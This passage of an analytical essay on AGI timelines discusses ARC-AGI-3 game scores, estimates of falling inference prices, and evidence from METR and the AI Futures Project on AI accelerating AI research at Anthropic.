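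In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that changes one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Results* lists top scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. The foundation doubts that scores on these puzzles reflect only quick learning. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that leading models had probably trained on very large numbers of similar puzzles. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's numerical codes for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not explained the codes or named the test.

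ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. To limit the value of earlier knowledge, the designers avoid words, numbers, familiar pictures and games similar to existing ones. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, so trying everything lowers it, but thinking between actions does not.

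The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, who could solve all of the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Leading models scored below 1% in March 2026, but some now match the baseline.

| Test taker | Date of result or release (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| People | Baseline | 100% |
| Leading models | March | Below 1% |
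| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard conditions | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning retained | September | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100% |

Some of the increase comes from a change in test conditions. The standard set-up discards a model's private reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning and summarise it once it grew too long. ARC Prize replied that it used the same conditions for every company for fairness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since decided to report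 both kinds of result. The November scores in the table probably come from runs that kept the reasoning, because the same list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with retained reasoning, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even in games it could solve. This is strong evidence that some current models can learn unfamiliar rules from very little experience.

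It is less certain how far this ability extends. The games are predictable, have fixed goals and take most people only a few minutes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability was. He expected many problems with open-ended work.

OpenAI could also have trained Astra on large numbers of similar games, as ARC Prize suspects developers did with the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize reports no evidence of this for Astra, but outsiders don't know its training data. A model can do well on the puzzles and badly on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

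Astra learned the games only in context, so whether its success narrows the learning gap depends on whether in-context learning counts as learning. People who think it does argue that humans also learn new tasks by building on what they already know. If a model reads the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool and then uses the tool correctly, it needs no more data than a programmer would. On this view, it makes no sense to compare a model's entire pretraining with a person's few hours of practice.

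As with GPT-3, sceptics say the model may only be recognising something from its training. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argued in March that models, unlike people, reason well only in subjects their training has covered. Astra's success in games designed not to rely on knowledge from training makes that argument less convincing, unless it had been trained on similar games.

In Frank's comparison, in-context learning seems to appear only after training on an enormous amount of text, while children learn new games after hearing a few million words. The limited-data experiments described above include no report of a model that can learn new games after so little text. Developers still need far more data than a child gets to train a model that learns quickly, even if that model can learn a short task as fast as an adult.

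For a business, a comparison on skills that take a person weeks or months to learn may matter more. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over only a few levels of a game, so its scores are weak evidence of whether a model could learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee.

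## What falling inference prices show and leave out

An AI that learns a job more slowly than a new employee can still be worth using to an employer if it does the work for much less money. The price of running AI therefore matters as much to the dispute as the learning gap. Everyone who has measured the price of a given level of ability finds that it has fallen, but estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year.

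### How a price trend is built

Researchers measure how fast inference prices fall by choosing a benchmark and a fixed score, such as the 33% that GPT-4 achieved on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. They find the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, then fit a line to the logarithm of its price over time. The slope gives the annual rate of decline. Epoch AI used this method in 2025 to track how the price of matching GPT-4's score fell.

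| Cheapest model so far to score at least 33% | Release date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, but not smoothly. It dropped twelvefold in one week in early 2024, then barely moved after May. Epoch AI's fitted line gives a decline of 40-fold a year, whereas the first and last prices alone give about 27-fold a year.

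Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year. The highest rate is based on only four models released over seven months, during which the price of matching GPT-4o on a science test fell 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. The drop would reach roughly 900-fold over a full year only if the same pace continued for another five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines might not last.

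### Why the estimates differ

A price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used. They also included many more models. They studied a later period, from April 2024 to November 2025, so they missed some of the steep early declines.

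Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for software repairs was 4.7-fold a year, but it came from 13 data points, too few to rule out a rise in cost.

Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the causes. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, open models became 4.6 times cheaper a year. The cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43. They attribute the remaining factor of 3.2 to algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and small models that imitate larger ones. Prices for all models fell 1.15 times as fast as those for open models, and they put this down to growing competition among sellers of closed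 models. Together,

3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3.

On competition mathematics, the algorithm factor is almost the same, but the factor for competition between sellers is 2.5. This matters for extending the trend because, as Gundlach and colleagues pointed out in an earlier post, competition stops lowering prices once sellers have no excess profit left, while technical progress may continue.

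Failed attempts also cost money. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculated the expected cost of a correct answer:

cost per attempt ÷ probability of success.

If an attempt costs $1 and one in five succeeds, a correct answer costs $5 on average. Erol and colleagues compared this cost per correct answer with the cost of hiring a human expert and used whichever was lower. They found that the cost of solving difficult mathematical problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Gundlach and colleagues express these results as annual price declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on AIME, a harder one. Including the expert's price may explain some of the difference, because a problem that no model can solve stays at that price and slows the average decline. The calculation leaves out the cost of checking which answers are correct.

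Coding tests suggest a faster decline. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a roughly 64-fold drop per year. Different ways of fitting the same data give estimates from about 33-fold to 146-fold per year.

*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) gives Epoch AI's latest estimate, which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each score, including with different reasoning settings and token limits, and found that the cost had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell. It describes a five-year trend,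 but Epoch AI extrapolated the prices before 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

The most quoted price decline is well above their average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004. The price per question fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, or about 80-fold a year.

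Prices seem to fall fastest when an ability is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman found that costs fell by 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year), but by only 32% a quarter after two years (less than 5-fold a year). They suggest this is because the first company with a new ability can charge extra until rivals catch up. Developers may also tune small models to well-known benchmarks, which would make the ability look cheaper than it is in ordinary work.

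The slowest estimated decline is for the market as a whole. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a measure of each model's capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Individual models' list prices fell by only about 7% a year, so nearly all of the saving came from switching to newer models.

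| Source | Period | What it prices | Annual decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Up to early 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Running a benchmark at a fixed score | About 5- to 10-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | May 2024 to February 2025 | A correct answer in mathematics | 3- to 25-fold |
| WeirdML results | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | A coding task at a fixed score | About 64-fold |
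| Emberson and Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | The cheapest way to a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens across the market at a given capability | 1.7-fold |

Zhu could not determine whether the price per completed task had fallen. The data had only one count of each model's tokens per task, from the summer of 2026, and covered 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest prices. Zhu's result therefore doesn't refute the 13-fold estimate.

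The estimate that prices fall 5- to 13-fold a year is the most useful one for forecasting the cost of AI labour because it covers whole tasks at a fixed quality. But it comes mostly from exam questions and games, which are much shorter and easier to mark than most jobs.

### Per token, per task and at the frontier

The price per token is the easiest measure of inference cost to look up. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But a task can become cheaper while tokens become more expensive. In his February 2026 article for Epoch AI, JS Denain compared two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. The total cost fell by about two thirds, although each token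 cost nearly three times as much.

That comparison holds quality fixed, but the cost of using the best available model has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top-scoring model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. They explain that this can happen even as older abilities get cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before. At the end of 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

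The two prices differ widely among current models. GPT-5.6 Luna answers a science question for $0.0004, while OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each, at least 250,000 times as much. The best models also remain expensive per token. The essay *commodifying thinking* puts Claude Fable at $50 per million output tokens, ten times the price of Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5.

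Higher spending accounts for some of the progress on benchmarks, but how much depends on the subject. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models improved about twice as fast as models at a fixed cost on GPQA Diamond, but only 12–14% faster on competition mathematics and software repair. Users with limited budgets would therefore have received most of the progress on those last two subjects too.

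### Ord and Denain on the cost of extra inference

Toby Ord, whose estimates of RL scaling costs pointed towards later AGI, also sees a lasting economic problem in the shift to longer reasoning. If RL helps mainly by letting models reason for longer, each new ability raises the cost per use. Developers can spread the cost of training over more customers, but they incur this cost every time the model is used.

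In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated how much agents cost to do work that would take a person an hour. He used METR's time horizons, which measure how long a person needs for the software tasks that an agent completes half the time. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly it finishes.

He took his figures from a METR chart that shows how agents' performance rises with spending. At first, the length of task an agent can manage grows faster than spending. Later, the returns diminish and eventually almost disappear.

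| Worker | Hourly cost on tasks well within its ability | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (90-minute tasks) |

An agent at its time horizon fails half the time, so the cost per success is higher still. If failures are easy to spot and retries are as likely to succeed as first attempts, o3's cost rises from $350 per hour of work to $700 per successful hour. Ord concluded that the headline trend in task length increasingly overstates what is economical. He called the evidence moderate because the chart covered few models and its prices for OpenAI's models might have been several times too high.

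Denain replied that all the models in Ord's analysis were among the best when they came out, so the analysis could not show how much cheaper their abilities became afterwards, as smaller models learned to imitate them, reasoning became more concise and chips improved. He gave the hypothetical example of an AI that becomes able to copy a complicated economic model's web interface for $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Denain agreed that the initial cost could be significant, and he expected the decline to slow eventually because a model below a certain size may be unable to act as a capable agent.

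Ord's and Denain's arguments are largely compatible because they concern different prices. A customer who always wants the newest ability may keep paying a great deal, as Ord expects, while any particular task soon becomes affordable, as Denain expects. A two-year delay between when AI can first do a task and when it can do it affordably hardly affects a forecast for 2043. The delay matters much more for 2027, when it could determine whether a company can run thousands of AI researchers or only a few.

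### How long it takes to reach a human wage

If the price of an ability falls by a constant factor each year, the time it takes to reach a target is

log(starting price ÷ target price) ÷ log(annual factor).

If an AI can do a job for $250 an hour, its price has to fall tenfold to reach the $25 target that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set for transformative AGI. That takes one year if prices fall 10-fold a year, or about 1.4 years (log 10 ÷ log 5) if they fall 5-fold a year.

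| Annual decline | From $250 to $25 an hour | From $2,500 to $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.7-fold | 4.5 years | 9.0 years |

The 3-fold row shows roughly what would remain if algorithms kept improving but hardware and competition brought no further savings. The last row uses Zhu's rate for the whole market.

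A constant rate is a simplification. A tenfold fall in price takes just over six months at the 66% quarterly decline that Emberson and Roodman found for new abilities, but about 18 months at 32%. An ability that starts at $250 may therefore reach $25 quickly, while one that starts at $25,000 could take longer to reach that price than its early price declines suggest.

Even so, these rates are hard to reconcile with the 16% probability of cheap inference in the ten-step estimate, which forecast that hardware would take 20 years to become 100 times more cost-effective. If the price of an existing ability falls 5-fold a year, it drops 100-fold in less than three years. But inference prices aren't evidence about the cost of the robots, which the $25 also has to cover.

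### Why a price trend cannot date the arrival of an ability

All these calculations assume that an AI can already do the job. Prices can be tracked only once a model has reached the chosen score. In Erol and colleagues' formula, the cost is infinite if the probability of success is zero. METR likewise notes in its July 2026 review of capability measures that the spending needed to reach a score is finite only if the model can reach it.

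The price of GPT-4-level answers fell steeply during 2024, but that decline did not indicate that AI would refute the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Now that it has, researchers can ask how quickly the cost of a proof of that difficulty is falling. They could not have used such a trend to predict the first proof.

The studies also include only abilities AI already has. Nobody has a price series for an AI swimming instructor, so how fast exam answers became cheaper can't show whether one is three or thirty years away. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* therefore frames the forecast around capabilities that exist today.

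Cheaper inference can still make a model useful for problems it rarely solves. METR's review cites results for AlphaCode, a DeepMind program for programming contests. It solved almost none of the problems on the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. If the cost of an attempt falls 1,000-fold, a user can make 1,000 attempts for the original price of one. As in RL, extra attempts help only where the model sometimes succeeds and success is easy to recognise.

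METR also cites research that attributes recent gains mainly to new models doing more tasks and doing them more reliably, with a smaller contribution from using less inference on the same tasks. A forecaster therefore needs other evidence to estimate when AI will first be able to do a job, and can then use the price trend to estimate how long it will take to become affordable. If AI can first do the job in 2030 at $2,500 an hour, a 5-fold annual decline would bring the cost to $25 an hour by about 2033. A ten-year error in the first date would change the forecast far more than the choice between a 5-fold and a 13-fold annual decline.

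### What agents cost on measured work

Ord's hourly figures cover models from 2025 and earlier. METR (2026) tested newer models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget below which the agent achieves more than a person would for the same money and above which it achieves less.

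Two prolific contestants suggested that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six agents, spending more than $10,000 in total, and estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. When METR rechecked the results, it found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real improvement, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had, so those two were better value than people on small budgets. At the same hourly rate, $3,000 pays for only 20 hours of human work, a small fraction of what people had already put into the contest.

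Cheaper tokens would not have changed the result much. Experiments on rented chips made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. If an agent spends $8,000 on experiments and $2,000 on its own inference, a tenfold fall in the price of inference lowers the total from $10,000 to $8,200, a saving of 18%. METR thought its agents ran experiments wastefully and that a better set-up could cut the cost significantly, but it did not expect this to increase the largest improvement the agents could find.

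The result comes from one problem, and METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, but it illustrates why the average price of an agent's work can be a poor guide. An agent may find the easy improvements for much less than a person would charge, then find no more however much is spent.

Comparing a model's price with a wage also makes sense only if the model does the job well enough. In November 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from their own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard expected of an employee. The models could still save staff time on parts of the work, but their price per token does not show what it would cost to replace an employee.

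### Whether shortages slowed the decline in 2026

Zhu's index suggests that the fall in token prices slowed in 2026. At a given capability, the price per token fell by more than half between January and December 2025. At that pace, the price would have fallen by about another 40% by July 2026. Zhu instead estimates a rise of about 5%, with a 95% interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

A shortage of chips or memory could explain this. Epoch AI wrote in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. A company that can sell all its capacity has little reason to pass on lower running costs to its customers, so prices can stay flat while costs fall.

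But supply has also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents increased 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity increased 2.6-fold. The first estimate also accounts for memory and the connections between chips, so a memory bottleneck does not seem to have stopped growth. Prices could still rise if demand grew faster than capacity.

The pause may also simply be a gap between releases of unusually good-value models. Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in two months of 2025, when such models entered the market. Several months without a comparable release would look much the same in the index as a shortage. GPT-5.6 Luna probably arrived too late in the period to affect the index much.

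A flat price per token also doesn't mean that tasks stopped getting cheaper, since newer models may use fewer tokens. Luna's very low cost per science question suggests that at least some tasks were still becoming much cheaper in mid-2026. To find out whether the shortage slowed the broader decline, researchers would need monthly records of how many tokens each model uses per task and of the prices customers pay after discounts.

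## Whether AI can speed up AI research enough to close the gap

An AI that learns inefficiently may still be good enough at AI research to find a better way to learn. Its successors could then learn new jobs as quickly as people do. A forecaster can therefore accept Patel's claims about current models and still expect AGI within a few years.

Christiano and Sanders agreed in 2023 that they disagreed most about how quickly AI would improve itself. If AI were doing most AI research by 2030, the ten-step table's probabilities for algorithms, fast learning and cheap inference would probably all be much too low.

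AI is well suited to some research on the learning gap. To test whether a new training method needs less data, a researcher can train two small models on the same text and compare their errors on text that neither has seen. No human has to judge the result, and Sanders's point about slow feedback from the real world hardly applies. An automated research system has already produced a leading entry in the BabyLM contest.

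Other parts of the problem are harder to automate. A method that reduces the data a model needs when training on 10 million words may fail at 10 trillion, and testing it at that scale takes a lot of computing. There is also no good automatic way to measure how much an office assistant has learned after six months on the job.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's researchers examined staff surveys, records of training computation and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

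Their main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the original index as a combination of 37 benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year earlier.

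METR's figure depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

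*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests. If it was catching up, progress at the field's frontier has accelerated less than progress at Anthropic.

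Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, Rodriguez reports, but for a different reason. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Ord's figure is the acceleration that remains after allowing for that jump. dprkay made a similar adjustment and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits the scores quite well.

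A composite index of benchmarks may also exaggerate progress because it favours tasks with checkable answers. METR lists this as one reason its estimate could be too high. Another is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the index can also miss progress. Scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

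METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the benchmark scores. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) quotes METR as saying it gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

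Taking the hidden evidence into account, METR judges overall that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR acknowledges that outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Its judgement is more credible because its team had not expected a substantial acceleration and so was probably not looking for evidence to confirm an existing view.

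Anthropic has since come close to METR's view. Its safety policy sets a threshold where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In August the company said the speed-up was below 2, though METR calculated 1.97 from its private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's latest stock market filing says the company has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

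### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress can accelerate without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models, an advance in training methods. METR therefore looked for causes other than AI doing research when it examined the acceleration at Anthropic. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR thought they did not explain why it lasted.

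METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Most of its reasons are redacted. The timing is consistent with AI being the main cause, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help.

The 80% applies to the increase in speed, so AI's contribution is

(1.9 − 1) × 0.8 = 0.72,

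and AI alone would make progress 1 + 0.72, or about 1.7 times, as fast as before. If the total acceleration is only 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3. If it is 3, the result is 2.6.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work. METR's interviewees likewise described AI mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarized the study as finding that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

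### What a doubling requires of the researchers

To double the overall pace of progress, AI must make researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

Part of each year's AI progress comes from using more computation to train models, and the rest comes from better methods. If the two contribute equally and training computation keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.

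Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods = √(labour × experiment computing).

If computing for experiments grows no faster than before, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times (3²) as much labour. The table applies the same calculation to other speed-ups.

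| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in methods | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 10 times | 19 times | 361 times |

These figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra allows for this and guesses that researchers at Anthropic may now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. This would be like giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day, rather than nine extra colleagues, who would get in each other's way.

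Staff surveys give a similar number. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because the employees put little effort into answering informal polls, and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already raised the issue of what exactly people were asked in an earlier survey and how long they spent answering. The match between 10 and 12 therefore adds little support for Cotra's estimate.

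By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argued from such figures that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagreed.

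One reply to Kwa considers what happens if coding is useless without a fixed amount of other work, such as planning. If that other work used to take half of a researcher's time, even instantaneous coding would let the researcher spend at most twice as much time on it, so useful code could at most double. An eightfold increase in code would then mean that much of the new code was written to test ideas that people would not previously have bothered with. Trying more ideas has some value, but perhaps not much if good ones are as rare as before.

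The same reasoning limits what partial automation can achieve. If AI takes over a share f of the work completely and people do the rest at their old speed, research can become at most

1 ÷ (1 − f)

times as fast. With f at 26%, Anthropic's figure for August, the limit is about 1.35. With f at 50%, it is 2, and the remaining half may well be the hardest. A tenfold gain requires AI to take over 90% of the work, or to help people do the rest much faster. If Claude did 26% unaided, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast.

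That seems a lot for work that includes judging results and deciding what to try next. The automated share has probably risen since August, and AI also lets researchers do things they would not otherwise have attempted. One employee told METR that colleagues had found promising directions entirely by giving Claude many ideas to try. Still, Anthropic's automation figure fits an AI speed-up of 1.3 better than one of 2. By Cotra's formula, a speed-up of 1.3 requires 2.6 times the labour.

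### Whether the speed-up can keep growing

In one extrapolation, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027 even if progress only continued at its recent pace. If better AI did more research and so produced still better AI, that point would come sooner, and progress beyond it would be much faster.

Limited computing power for experiments is the most concrete obstacle. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT contest, experiments accounted for most of the cost of an agent's work, so cheaper AI labour would barely have changed the total. Based on the last row of the table above, making overall progress ten times as fast could take 361 times the labour, even before ideas become harder to find. A company can run hundreds of copies of an AI, but the copies need chips that could otherwise run experiments.

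Cotra's formula also assumes, fairly optimistically, that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing. This may not hold if some experiments have to run at full scale, because more and better researchers might still have to wait for the same training runs.

Better research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, could reduce the obstacle by getting more useful results from the same chips. If a team with ordinary taste learns something useful from one experiment in ten, and a better team from one in three, the second team gets more than three times as many useful results from the same amount of computing. This is why the AI Futures Project makes research taste central to its forecasts, and why coding speed alone is a poor guide to when AI can replace researchers.

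Progress keeps accelerating only if AI research becomes more productive faster than further advances become harder. Suppose, for illustration, that progress that used to take a year now takes six months, and each such step makes AI research 1.5 times as productive. If each step also makes the next one 1.2 times as hard, the next takes 6 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 4.8 months, and the one after that takes 3.8. If each step makes the next 1.8 times as hard, the next takes 7.2 months and the acceleration fades. Researchers call continued acceleration without extra chips a software-only singularity.

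METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing for training and experiments would become a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these limits changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so outsiders cannot check the part of the study that matters most for judging whether a doubling could become a larger speedup.

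### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues fed METR's result into their model of AI progress, which simulates many futures with different assumptions about, for example, how quickly AI's research taste improves. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the team's, the model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. The team then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-times speedup. In half of those, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives by February 2027.

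They also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Forecast for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
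| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving AI, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on recent data from one company. The earliest date also comes from the method that depends most on a model that had just made a bad prediction. In a typical simulated future that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's statement that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions alone. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

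Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in the original model but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly and warned that their calculations might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the broad result. Their final forecasts combine all the methods with their own judgement. All of them now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030. Since a SAR can do all the coding at an AI company, the 2027 forecast implies an automated coder by the same date. They put the chance of TED-AI, which matches or beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work, at 35–65% before 2028.

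These probabilities assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the team argues urgently for one. They also imply faster progress than OpenAI's stated goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028.

The learning gap matters most between the second and third of those milestones, SAR and TED-AI. Heavy training made AI good at mathematics, and heavy training on code and experiments could produce a SAR. TED-AI has to do nearly every kind of remote work, including jobs with little data. For TED-AI to follow within months, SARs would have to find much better learning methods very quickly, or make it cheap to train AI heavily for each job. If a SAR arrived in 2027 but TED-AI didn't arrive until the 2030s, the forecasters would have been right about research and Patel largely right about everything else.

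### Mowshowitz, Christiano and Patel

Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project has moved in the right direction but a little too far. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He is cautious because the data are noisy and small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move a predicted date a long way. He also thought METR's findings should have changed fewer minds, because they roughly matched what AI companies had been saying about themselves for months.

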